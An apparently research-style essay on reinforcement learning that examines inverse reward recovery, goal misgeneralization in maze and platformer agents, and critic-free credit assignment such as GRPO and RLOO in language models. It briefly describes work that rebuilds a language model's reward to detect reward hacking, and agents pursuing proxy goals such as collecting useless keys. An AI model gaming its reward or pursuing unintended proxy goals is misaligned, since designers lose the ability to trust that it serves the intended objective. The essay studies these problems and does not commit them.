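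One constant is still unknown. Adding 5 to the reward for both actions in S would not change the policy at any discount, because the agent always passes through S exactly once. Cao and colleagues make the same point about any state that an agent leaves and never revisits.

The test problem was randomly generated, with 10 states and 5 actions. Given a single policy with a discount of 0.95, a numerical search run from six starting points reproduced the policy almost perfectly but got the reward wrong. When the optimal policy for a discount of 0.25 was added, the search consistently found the true reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller.

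The two conditions must differ substantially. With discounts of 0.9 and 0.89, the last step of the calculation above would divide by 0.01, multiplying any error in the log-odds by 100.

A more serious obstacle for a trained network is that the theorem requires a second policy that is optimal under the new conditions. Changing the environment around a finished policy doesn't make the policy optimal for a new discount. Someone has to retrain it on the same reward, and anyone who can do that still has access to the reward.

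Developers who kept the reward function can replace the critic much more directly by starting the policy in K many times and averaging the returns. A hundred attempts would give the plain value of 0.88 with a standard error of about 0.03. The average estimates the value of the finished policy and doesn't depend on how well the critic learned.

The method requires restarting from the same state. This is easy for a language model writing text, because engineers can give it any partial answer to continue. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that restarting is often impossible for agents that act in the world, because actions such as sending an email or deleting a file can't be undone.

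Economists have long faced the same ambiguity, and they usually deal with it by assuming they know the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action. For example, they may assume that doing nothing has a reward of 0. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, Kang (2026) proves that a standard economic model of repeated choice gives the same probabilities as entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, and traces the classical result on what can be inferred from such choices to Magnac and Thesmar (2002).

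In the example, suppose that walking on and leaving both have a reward of 0. Then V(K) = −0.5 × ln(0.119) = 1.06 and V(S) = −0.5 × ln(0.129) = 1.03, and all the rewards follow without a critic. But this assumption rules out the second column, where leaving has a reward of −1.063, and the observer cannot check from the policy whether the assumption is true.

### How far recovery goes in practice

Even with a correct anchor, recovery from data is imperfect. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* tests its method in a simulated environment where the anchor action's true reward is 0. The correlation between recovered and true rewards was 0.66 with 200 recorded trajectories and 0.73 with 2,500, although the anchor action was also more common in the larger dataset. Adding 5,000 separate records of the rewards people received, without their actions, cut the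 mean squared error by about half on a problem with 20 actions, compared with using the anchor alone.

Part of this error comes from estimating the policy from a sample of its actions. Someone who has the network can avoid that part by reading the probabilities directly. More data can't remove the ambiguity between rewards that produce the same behavior. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the squared error in a linear reward model shrinks in proportion to 1/n with n recorded trajectories, but their error measure ignores differences between rewards that behavior can't reveal. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, get a unique answer by using a least-squares rule to choose one of the compatible rewards, and they say explicitly that this doesn't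 remove the ambiguity.

For language models, the most direct attempt at recovery is the one by Oh and colleagues. Language models often train with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning, instead of a bonus for entropy. If β is the strength of the penalty, the optimal policy satisfies

A(s,a) = β·log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s))

This log-ratio was computed for publicly released pairs of models and used to score agents' steps. Across five benchmarks and four model families, it was better than scores based on the model's confidence at choosing the best of several attempts and at predicting whether an attempt would succeed. It also beat reward models that other researchers had trained for the purpose.

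The results suggest that the probabilities of real language models carry usable information about the relative worth of actions, even though real training falls well short of the optimum the formula assumes. Practice departs from the formula in other ways too. The reference can't be too similar to the trained model or too different from it, and Oh and colleagues chose whichever way of combining token scores worked best on each task. Their argument for PPO-style clipping assumes the trained policy stays close to the reference, but clipping limits only the change from one batch to the next.

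The log-ratio gives only advantages. Oh and colleagues show that when the environment responds unpredictably, the exact reward also depends on V, which the two models don't supply. For text without outside responses, they describe earlier work that treats each token's log-ratio as its reward. By Cao and colleagues' theorem, this amounts to setting v = 0 in every state, as in the third column of the table. This choice is harmless for the total over an answer, but the reward it assigns to any single token is arbitrary.

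An observer can recover much more about whole answers. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) gives an identity for the case where an answer counts as one action: its reward equals β times its log-ratio, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share this constant, so an observer who knows β can calculate the exact difference between their rewards. They still can't tell whether an intermediate step, such as checking a calculation, earned reward itself or only made a rewarded ending more likely.

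Researchers have also begun to rebuild the reward of a trained language model as a separate network. *IR³* (2026) does this to look for reward hacking, where a model scores well in ways its designers didn't intend, and then searches the rebuilt network for the features responsible. *Learning from Failures* (2025) describes ambiguity about which reward was used in training as a central limitation of such methods, and reports sharper and more stable reconstructions when the procedure gives special attention to failures. Stability doesn't establish accuracy, because a method can settle on the same compatible reward every time even if training used a different one.

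## Would the discarded critic have told us what the policy pursues?

An exact critic would supply the state values that the policy leaves undetermined. Some people who work on AI safety also hope that engineers might be able to read a system's goals directly from its critic, and perhaps change them there, because a critic scores situations by how good they are.

### Values as critic outputs

*Human preferences as RL critic values* (Herd, 2023) argues, by comparison with the brain, that human values are much the same thing as values in reinforcement learning. If a red light always comes on three seconds before a hungry mouse gets food, the mouse's dopamine system gradually starts responding to the light and stops responding to the food. A temporal-difference error would shift in the same way once a critic had learned that the light predicts food. Herd extends the idea to abstractions, so that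 when people say they value freedom, the thought of freedom triggers their critic.

To apply the proposal to an artificial system, engineers would prompt the system to think about something like human flourishing, then turn up all the weights that lead from its active concepts into the critic. Herd expects this to be easier than making sense of everything else in the network, but notes that someone must still decide what the system should value and find out what its internal concepts represent, and that the values might shift later. Steven Byrnes sets out a similar idea in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, but doesn't claim to know whether it would lead to a good future.

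A commenter on Herd's post objected that heroin would strongly excite most people's reward circuitry, yet most people don't want it. The commenter argued that this aversion is stored in the actor, as a result of the person's history, so someone who had only the reward circuitry would get the person's values wrong. Herd replied that the critic trained the actor and so remains in charge, "minus generalization errors". Herd added that when people plan by imagining an outcome and judging it, the critic supplies the judgment directly, but when they act from habit, the critic may play no part until the action is over.

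A policy deployed without its critic acts only habitually. Editing the critic would not affect the policy's behavior until training resumed, and reading it would help us learn what the policy pursues only if the generalization errors were small.

### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured goal misgeneralization in both the policy and the critic. This is their term for when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for.

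Their main example is a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, 10, and ends the episode. They trained the agent with PPO on 100,000 generated levels and always put the coin against the wall at the right end.

When the coin was then placed at random, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. It missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so it wasn't completely indifferent. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

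Langosco and colleagues tested what the critic had learned by comparing its estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. This is a reasonable thing to learn from levels where being near the end predicted reward just as well as being near the coin.

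An engineer who had kept this critic and run the same comparison would therefore have had a useful warning that training had given no value to the coin itself. But the engineer would have needed to suspect a problem with the coin beforehand to choose those images.

### Through the wall

The critic would have been a worse guide to what the agent pursued instead. Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin had been during training. If the policy had been pursuing what the critic valued, the agent would have stopped there or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

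The critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall, and the policy had learned to move right. Both were proxies for reaching the coin, and they coincided perfectly in training.

Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and critic have different inductive biases, so they tend to learn different solutions when several fit the training data. The way the policy learns suggests a more specific explanation. Moving right was better than the alternatives almost everywhere in a training level, so the updates kept raising its probability. To learn to stop at the wall, the policy would have had to go past it and do worse, which no training level allowed. The critic's estimate could therefore peak at the wall without the policy ever learning to prefer staying there.

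The policy's and critic's outputs diverged even though a single convolutional network processed the image for both, and only their output layers were separate. Sharing a network therefore doesn't guarantee that a critic's estimates describe the policy's behavior. Fully separate networks give even less reason to expect this, because their internal features can differ much more.

The peak also doesn't by itself show a goal. A critic predicts reward, and during training reward was nearest just before the agent touched the coin. A high estimate there means that reward usually comes soon after, which is different from the policy tending to seek the place out.

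### Keys and chests

Moving to the right-hand end is a poor example of instrumental worth, because the end of the level was just where the coin happened to be. Langosco and colleagues' Keys and Chests experiment, based on a 2019 suggestion by Matthew Barnett, is much closer to the key-and-door example. The agent moves through a maze and picks up any key it reaches. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key is used up. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for keys.

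The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys in its inventory, which was displayed in the corner of the screen.

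Training never discouraged this. An agent that has collected k keys in a maze with c chests can open at most min(k, c) chests. In a maze with 5 keys and 10 chests, each key lets the agent open one more chest, so it should collect them all, and there are always at least 5 more unopened chests than keys in hand. In a maze with 10 keys and 5 chests, the sixth key adds nothing, and fetching it delays the remaining rewards. To do well in both mazes, the policy would have needed to learn "collect a key if there are more unopened chests than keys in hand", but in training that condition was always true, so a policy that ignored it did just as well.

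This is the clearest small case of an agent pursuing a means for its own sake. In training, keys were valuable only because of the chests, and the agent kept pursuing keys when they no longer had that value. In the earlier key-and-door example, an observer couldn't tell whether the reward was for the key or the door. Here we know the reward was for the chests, but in new mazes the policy behaved as if it were for the keys.

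Even so, the behavior doesn't establish that the agent valued keys as an end. It might have learned to gather keys first and open chests afterwards. Its pursuit of the inventory pictures in the corner counts somewhat against that reading, because those pictures never opened a chest and would attract only an agent drawn to the appearance of keys.

The experiment also can't show that losing the critic caused the habit, because the agent acquired it while training with a critic throughout, with λ at 0.95. Langosco and colleagues ran no version without a critic, and their analysis of critic estimates covers only CoinRun. If the critic also gave surplus keys a high value, keeping it would have shown us the mistake. If it gave them no value, the critic had learned the purpose of the keys even though the policy had not. Given the CoinRun result, we can't safely guess which is true from the agent's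 behavior.

A language model can show a weaker form of the same tendency. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent in a grid where a locked door blocked the way to the goal. The agent fetched the key, unlocked the door and reached the goal every time. When the key had no use, the agent still picked it up in 17% of attempts. Some of those pickups may have been accidental, since in the locked-door version the agent collected the key automatically by entering its square. A language model's training data also includes a lot of text about keys and doors, so the behaviour needn't come from reinforcement learning.

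### If engineers treated the critic's values as goals

The keys show a problem with Herd's proposal even when the critic is accurate. The critic gives each state a single number, which doesn't distinguish holding a useful key from reaching something good in itself. Engineers who read a list of goals from the critic would get means and ends mixed together.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines a related mistake, in which an assistant learning a person's goals treats some of the means as ends. It gives a simple example in which this leads to very bad outcomes, even though a reward for useful intermediate states might seem only to guide the assistant along the path the person would have taken.

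The key-and-door example shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent in K may also wait, keeping the key, and engineers reward it with the critic's value of 0.5 for every step it waits. With a discount of 0.9, waiting forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, while opening the door is worth 1, so the agent would never open the door. Potential-based shaping avoids this because it subtracts a state's value when the agent leaves it. With K's potential set to 0.5, each step of waiting would give 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05, so the agent would gain nothing by waiting.

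### How often training must separate the means from the end

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how often the stand-in and the true goal must conflict during training for the agent to learn the true goal. In the paper, a level is "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the stand-in perfectly on it and still do badly on the true goal.

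Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, a share α of training levels are distinguishing, and training stops at some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. A policy that always pursues the stand-in loses nothing on the ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at this policy, which can do very badly after deployment if most levels there are distinguishing. The theorem doesn't show that training will produce such a policy, only that it can.

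Their remedy is to change which levels the agent trains on. A policy's regret on a level is the gap between its return and the best possible return there. In minimax regret training, an adversary picks the levels where regret is largest, and the policy trains to reduce it. If the agent ignores the cheese in a maze and heads for the corner where the cheese usually is, the adversary can pick mazes with the cheese elsewhere. A policy that gets the best possible return on every level has zero regret, so any policy within ε of the minimax optimum has an average regret of at most ε on any mix of levels. The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose.

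Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. In a new version of Keys and Chests, ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. With standard training on a fixed mix of levels, the agent pursued the wrong goal there until the share of distinguishing levels reached about 10%. The threshold was also about 10% in a maze where the cheese was usually in one corner, but about 1% in a maze where it was usually on a dish. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is evidently not a general rule.

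Regret-based training usually needed far fewer distinguishing levels. The strongest version could edit levels as well as choose them, and it had access to the exact best return for each level. It learned the intended goal in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested.

In real training, the best possible return is rarely known exactly. When the same method estimated it from the highest return the agent had achieved on a level, it did worse than standard training in Keys and Chests. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom reached a high return there by chance. The method therefore underestimated the regret and failed to favor the levels that would have taught the agent when to stop collecting keys. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a critic's predictions might improve the estimate.

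All of these agents had critics, since they trained with PPO and generalized advantage estimation, so the presence of a critic can't explain why some learned when to leave keys alone and others didn't. The difference came from the levels they had trained on.

### Goals that outlast their reward

Training often has several stages with different rewards, and a habit learned in an early stage may persist in a later stage that doesn't reward it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with agents in small mazes that learned to reach an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching the object gave a reward of 1, and each step that didn't reach it gave a penalty of 0.1. Some agents trained on one object and others trained on two in sequence, with 3 million steps for each object.

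There were 108 such training sequences and another 190 that included a distracting object, for a total of 298 agents. Brown and Young then placed every agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first, with 100 attempts for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although they had never had to choose between two goals in training. For each agent, a single score per object, similar to a chess rating, predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores.

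Preferences from the first stage persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When a feature appeared in both goals, the agent's preference for it grew stronger, which weakened the preferences it learned for new features. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross therefore had a much weaker preference for crosses than one trained on a red cross alone.

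Brown and Young predict these results with latent policy gradients, a method that replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, one for each color or shape. An object's value v depends on the numbers for its features, and the agent pursues the object with probability e^v/(1 + e^v). The method simulates each stage of training by adjusting the numbers to increase the sum of the probability of reaching that stage's goal and an entropy bonus with temperature τ. The adjustments stop when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. Another set of parameters, shared by all agents, represents how easily the network learns each feature and how much learning one feature affects the others.

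Both effects also appear in a simplified version where all features are equally easy to learn and there is no spillover between them. With τ = 0.5, each stage pushes the goal's value to 2, and the push is split equally between its two features.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

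When training on the red cross begins, red already contributes 1 of the required 2, so red and cross share the remaining 1. No diamonds appear in the second stage, so diamond keeps its value. Past advantages persist in a policy's logits in the same way.

With 57 parameters fitted across all 298 agents, the method correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, excluding near-ties. A version that used only the last stage of training reached 77.3%. A version that used every stage but ignored their order reached 87.1%, so which goals an agent had trained on mattered much more than their order. The method also predicted the preferences of two-stage agents reasonably well when fitted only to single-stage ones.

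Whether an agent follows color or shape depends on the particular colors and shapes. These agents usually followed shape, but when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

The predictions use only the history of training, not the critic's estimates. These agents had a policy head and a value head on one shared network, and during the second stage the critic learned only from rewards for the second goal. Training therefore put no more pressure on the critic than on the policy to revise whatever it had learned about the first goal. The training record easily explains an agent's attraction to blue diamonds, but an engineer who knew only the final reward, or who read the final critic as a forecast of that reward, could not have explained it.

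Brown and Young used only mazes, one network design, PPO and at most two stages, with a single random seed per agent. Language models go through more stages, and their goals may not break down neatly into features such as color and shape.

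## How does a useful step earn credit when there is no critic?

All the maze agents described so far trained with a critic. Many language models now train without one, and their only reward usually comes at the end of the answer. A model that stops halfway through a problem to check its arithmetic gets no reward for the check itself, and no learned function predicts what the check is worth. Models trained this way still learn habits like checking, because the algorithm scores the whole answer and applies that score to every token in it. Over many answers, the steps that tend to accompany high scores become more likely.

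### REINFORCE and the leave-one-out baseline

The basic method is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. For a language model, the algorithm samples an answer y to a prompt x, obtains its score R, and moves the policy's parameters in the direction

(R − b)·∇log π(y|x) = (R − b)·Σ_t ∇log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. The same factor, R − b, multiplies every term. The baseline b cancels on average, as the critic's estimate does at λ = 1, provided b doesn't depend on the answer it is compared with.

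Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued for using this method when training language models on human preferences. No token before the last earns a true reward, so they treated the entire answer as a single action. A simple baseline is the average of all past rewards, but that average is the same for an easy prompt and a hard one. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples k answers to the same prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

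A_i = R_i − (1/(k−1))·Σ_{j≠i} R_j

An answer's baseline must exclude that answer's own score. Otherwise the baseline would depend on the answer and, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, the estimate would no longer be exactly unbiased.

Ahmadian and colleagues also trained a seven-billion-parameter model using PPO with λ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Reward fell as λ decreased, so relying more on the critic's predictions did harm. They suggest that a pretrained model needs less noise reduction than a robot learning from scratch, because it already puts nearly all its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step. RLOO did better than PPO on every dataset and model they tried.

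### Group-relative policy optimization

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO and gave two reasons for dropping the critic: its size, and the difficulty of making it accurate at every token when only the last token gets a score. GRPO samples a group of G answers to each question and computes

Â_i = (R_i − μ)/σ

where μ is the mean of the group's scores and σ is their standard deviation. Every token in answer i gets the same Â_i, which then goes into PPO's clipped update. With 64 answers to each question, this training raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

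Suppose a model answers a question four times, and an automatic checker gives two right answers a score of 1 and two wrong answers a score of 0. The mean and standard deviation of the scores are both 0.5. Both right answers include a step that checks the arithmetic. One right answer and one wrong answer also include a stock phrase, such as "let us proceed carefully".

| Answer | Score | Checks arithmetic | Stock phrase | RLOO credit | GRPO credit |
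|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | yes | +0.67 | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | yes | no | +0.67 | +1 |
| 3 | 0 | no | yes | −0.67 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | no | no | −0.67 | −1 |

If the policy includes the check half the time, an answer that includes it pushes the log-odds of checking by half the answer's credit, and an answer that omits it pushes them by minus half its credit. Answers 1 and 2 included the check and succeeded, so each pushes the log-odds up by 0.5. Answers 3 and 4 omitted it and failed, so each also pushes them up by 0.5. The average push is 0.5. For the stock phrase, the four pushes are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5, which cancel.

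The pushes on the phrase won't always cancel. If the phrase has no effect on the score and each answer has a 50% chance of including it, there are 16 equally likely patterns for this group, and the pushes cancel in only 6. In one of the 16, the phrase appears in exactly the two right answers and gets the same push of 0.5 as the check, so nobody could tell the useful step from the coincidence using that group alone.

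If the policy stayed fixed through 100 groups like this one, the pushes on the check would add up to 50, while those on the phrase would typically add up to about 2.5 in one direction or the other. The reward doesn't reverse the phrase's drift, because the reward is the same with or without the phrase. A finished policy may therefore have small habits that never helped it.

### The same direction on average, with more noise

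Giving every token in an answer the same credit moves the policy, on average, in the same direction as a perfect critic would. Individual tokens can still get the wrong credit, as when an answer begins well and then makes a sign error, and the good beginning gets the same penalty as the error.

Consider one token a_t, chosen in state s_t. Over all the ways the answer could continue, the average score is by definition Q(s_t,a_t). So R·∇log π(a_t|s_t) averages out to Q(s_t,a_t)·∇log π(a_t|s_t). Subtracting either b or V(s_t) makes no difference to the average, since both are baselines, and so

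E[(R − b)·∇log π(a_t|s_t)] = E[A(s_t,a_t)·∇log π(a_t|s_t)]

Suppose a particular opening raises the chance of a right answer from 0.5 to 0.8. An exact critic would credit the opening with 0.3 every time. Whole-answer credit with a baseline of 0.5 gives it +0.5 when the answer is right, which happens 80% of the time, and −0.5 when it is wrong. That also averages 0.3, but with a standard deviation of 0.4, so a single answer gives a poor estimate of the opening's value. Averaging over 100 answers reduces the uncertainty to about 0.04.

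Noise also grows with the length of the task, as Wei and colleagues found, because the algorithm shares one reward among more actions.

GRPO's credit is also less uniform than the formula suggests. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) proves this for groups in which some answers begin with the same words. Suppose three of four answers share an opening sentence, two of those three are right, and the fourth answer is wrong. GRPO gives the opening +1, +1 and −1, a total of 1, which has the same effect as giving it 1/3 in each of the three answers. That 1/3 equals (2/3 − 1/2)/(1/2), where 2/3 is the success rate of answers with this opening and the two 1/2s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The opening is therefore credited according to its success rate, an estimate of its worth, although GRPO never calculates that rate.

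The proof assumes one update per batch, so clipping has no effect. Sullivan and Koller found that shared openings were common in real training runs on mathematics problems. Once an answer diverges from all the others in its group, its score is the only evidence of how useful each later token was.

If most answers with a given opening fail, the opening gets negative credit even in an answer that succeeds, so training discourages the start of a good answer. They regard this as a flaw, but an exact critic would do the same, because the opening really did lower that policy's chance of success. Still, a version that corrects for how many answers share each opening learned about twice as fast.

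### What the group mean and the division change

Unlike the RLOO baseline, the mean in GRPO includes the answer's own score. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that this only multiplies the credit by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. In the group of four, a right answer gets 0.5 before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, three quarters of the 0.67 it gets under RLOO. Lowering the learning rate by the same factor would have the same effect.

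Dividing by the standard deviation matters more. If k of the G answers are right, Bay and Yearick show that the group's update is exactly

σ·(s̄₊ − s̄₋), where σ = √(k(G − k))/G

Here s̄₊ is the average of ∇log π(y|x) over the right answers and s̄₋ is the same average over the wrong ones. Without the division by σ, the factor in front is σ² instead of σ. With right-or-wrong scoring, the division changes how much each question counts but not the average direction of its update.

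| Right answers out of 8 | Credit for a right / wrong answer, GRPO | Credit without the division | Size of update, GRPO | Size of update without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1 / −1 | +0.5 / −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +0.875 / −0.125 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GRPO's update for a whole group is largest when the answers split evenly. Dividing by the standard deviation narrows the gap, so a group with one right answer among eight has 66% as much influence as an evenly split group, instead of 44%. *What Broke & Why* describes the formula as loudest on questions that are almost decided. This is true of the credit for that one right answer, which at 2.65 is the largest in the table.

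With large groups, GRPO maximizes 2·arcsin√p instead of the success rate p, a result Bay and Yearick credit to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. A small gain on a question the model solves 5% of the time then counts 2.3 times as much as the same gain on one it solves half the time. A habit that helps mainly on very hard or very easy questions therefore gets more reinforcement than its effect on the average score justifies. For this reason, a variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

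The policy learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same score. If the model solves a question with probability p, this happens to a group of G answers with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a question the model solves 5% of the time, that is 66% of groups of eight. Bay and Yearick estimate a rate of 44% across 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates. The variant DAPO discards these groups and samples more.

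A step that raised the chance of success from 1% to 5% gets no credit if all eight answers fail, though an accurate critic would have given it credit. A check that appears in every answer also gets no credit if all eight succeed, much as the advantage of taking the key shrank once the policy nearly always took it.

### A record of the training and a record in the model

Training without a critic removes bootstrapping. REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO update each token's probability using the scores of finished answers, without any forecast.

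A policy trained without a critic can't inherit a critic's early errors, but it can learn accidental patterns from the sampled outputs, as with the stock phrase.

It also makes the history of a habit easier to reconstruct. Suppose the engineers log every prompt, answer and score. They could find the groups in which the model checked its arithmetic and compare the scores of those answers with the rest. They would also know which checker gave the scores, so they could learn something about both how much the habit was worth and which reward it served. Their estimate of the habit's worth would be rough, because answers that reach a checking step may already have been going well.

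The log is most reliable when the score comes from a test of the result. If the score comes from a reward model, the log records only a network's estimate of how good the answer is. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO in which a separate model scores each reasoning step, so a step can earn credit without leading to a right answer.

After each update the algorithm discards the four scores, their mean of 0.5 and the four advantages, and keeps only the changed weights. In the group where the stock phrase happened to appear in exactly the two right answers, the log-odds of the phrase and of the check would move by the same amount. Someone with logs from many groups could see that the check helped and the phrase didn't, but from the policy alone they would see only that it tends to write both.

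A record of purpose in the training process is therefore different from one in the trained model. Critic-free training can leave an excellent record of the process, if someone saves it, because every update can be traced to a specific answer. But it leaves no separate network that estimates worth, which is what engineers lose when they discard a critic.

### How much did language-model critics know?

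Losing the critic may matter less for language models than it seems, because several research groups have tested critics and found that they often provide little information about individual steps.

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) measured the value of partial solutions by having the policy continue each one 256 times and counting how often it succeeded. It compared these values with the estimates of a critic trained alongside a seven-billion-parameter model on MATH. Early in training, few of the critic's estimates were within 0.05 of the measured value, and the share rose to 65% at best. The critic often rated hopeless partial solutions as good ones. Its errors grew later in the solution, perhaps because early steps resemble the training data more closely than later ones do.

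They also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave its highest estimate to the best one. For most of training, it did little better than the 20% expected by chance. By the usual measure the critic was well trained, since its estimates explained 70% to 90% of the variation in returns. Both results can be true if most of that variation is between easy and hard problems, because a critic can then explain it by learning which problems the policy tends to solve, without learning much about which steps help.

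Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with direct measurement. At each boundary between reasoning steps, VinePPO samples nine continuations from the policy and averages their scores to estimate V. The difference between successive values is the step's advantage. The continuations are used only for these estimates, not to train the policy. Each round of training took up to five times as long as with PPO, but VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time, and it also beat RLOO and GRPO. Its estimates of each step's worth are far more accurate than the critic's, but like GRPO's group means, they are temporary, and only their effect on the policy remains after training.

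In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a bigger critic would be more accurate. They trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of a fixed eight-billion-parameter policy, repeating the training ten times at each size. The errors were about the same at every size and varied a lot between repeats. The task may be too hard for a network that has to output a number in one pass, since judging a half-finished proof can require working out how the rest would go.

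The proposed remedy is a critic that reasons in writing before it gives a score from 0 to 10. The critic's prompt includes the policy's size and recent success rate, because the worth of a partial answer depends on which policy will finish it. Even GPT-5, a much stronger model, made poor estimates without training on this policy. The table shows how often each critic picked the best of several candidate continuations.

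| Candidates | Chance | Ordinary critic | Critic that reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The ordinary critic is better than chance here, but with two candidates it is still wrong four times in ten. The reasoning critic improved the policy modestly. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, PPO scored 51.9% with the reasoning critic and 50.4% with an ordinary critic, while GRPO scored 50.2% and RLOO 49.9%. PPO with the reasoning critic used about 2.1 times as much compute as standard PPO.

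In *TPPO* (October 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues tested whether a critic's estimates rise and fall with the chance of success. They marked nine points in each answer, ran 128 continuations from each point, and recorded whether the chance of success rose or fell from one point to the next. The critic got the direction right 50.3% of the time at the start of training and 45.9% at the end. In one example, the policy correctly found that sin²x = 0 in the case it was considering, then wrongly concluded that x = 0 was the only solution. The measured chance of success dropped by 0.992, while the critic's estimate rose by 0.036.

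TPPO changes what the critic outputs. It is based on an identity that follows from Bayes' rule when answers are simply right or wrong. The log-odds of V change with each token by

log( Pr[token | success] / Pr[token | failure] )

A step that is more common in answers that go on to succeed, such as a check, raises the odds of success, while a stock phrase that is equally common in successes and failures leaves the odds unchanged. The TPPO critic outputs one increment per token, and the running total is its estimate of V. It still learns only from the final scores, so its increments are not guaranteed to match the true ones.

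With the new critic, the policy's average mathematics score was 7.0 points higher than with ordinary PPO for a four-billion-parameter model and 8.4 points higher for an eight-billion-parameter one. Ordinary PPO did slightly worse than GRPO in both cases. When Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of critic on the same fixed policy, the new one got the direction of change right only 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for the ordinary one, so most of the benefit probably came from better estimates of V at each point. The main experiments used λ = 1, where the advantage is the final score minus V. In the later stages of training, the advantage had the right sign 15 to 20 percentage points more often with the new critic than with the ordinary one.

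These results agree with the finding in *Hista and Numca* that a critic's estimates can collapse to one number per problem. GRPO's group mean is also one number per problem, which helps explain why dropping the critic hurt performance so little. The critic that Liu, Cohen and colleagues kept did better, probably because they tested tone, which a reader can judge from the text so far, whereas the worth of a step in a proof depends on work that hasn't been done yet. Most of the evidence against critics comes from mathematics and from models of 14 billion parameters or fewer.

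### Who trains with a critic now

By 2025, training without a critic was the norm for reasoning models. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) lists DAPO and the Qwen models, which use a GRPO variant called GSPO, among the successes of critic-free training. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes SWE-RL, which used GRPO to train a model to repair software. The model solved 41% of the problems in a human-checked benchmark. *AgentMath* (2025) used GRPO to train a model that solves math problems with tools, and *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) used RLOO.

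Some developers kept the critic throughout. In 2025, Open-Reasoner-Zero used plain PPO and *VAPO* used a modified version. More have returned to it in 2026, mostly for agents that carry out long tasks. *ClawGym II* (2026) treats PPO with a critic and GRPO without one as the two mainstream options for agents and tries both. *NINJA* (2026), which trains an agent to find the code responsible for a reported bug, got better results from PPO than from DAPO.

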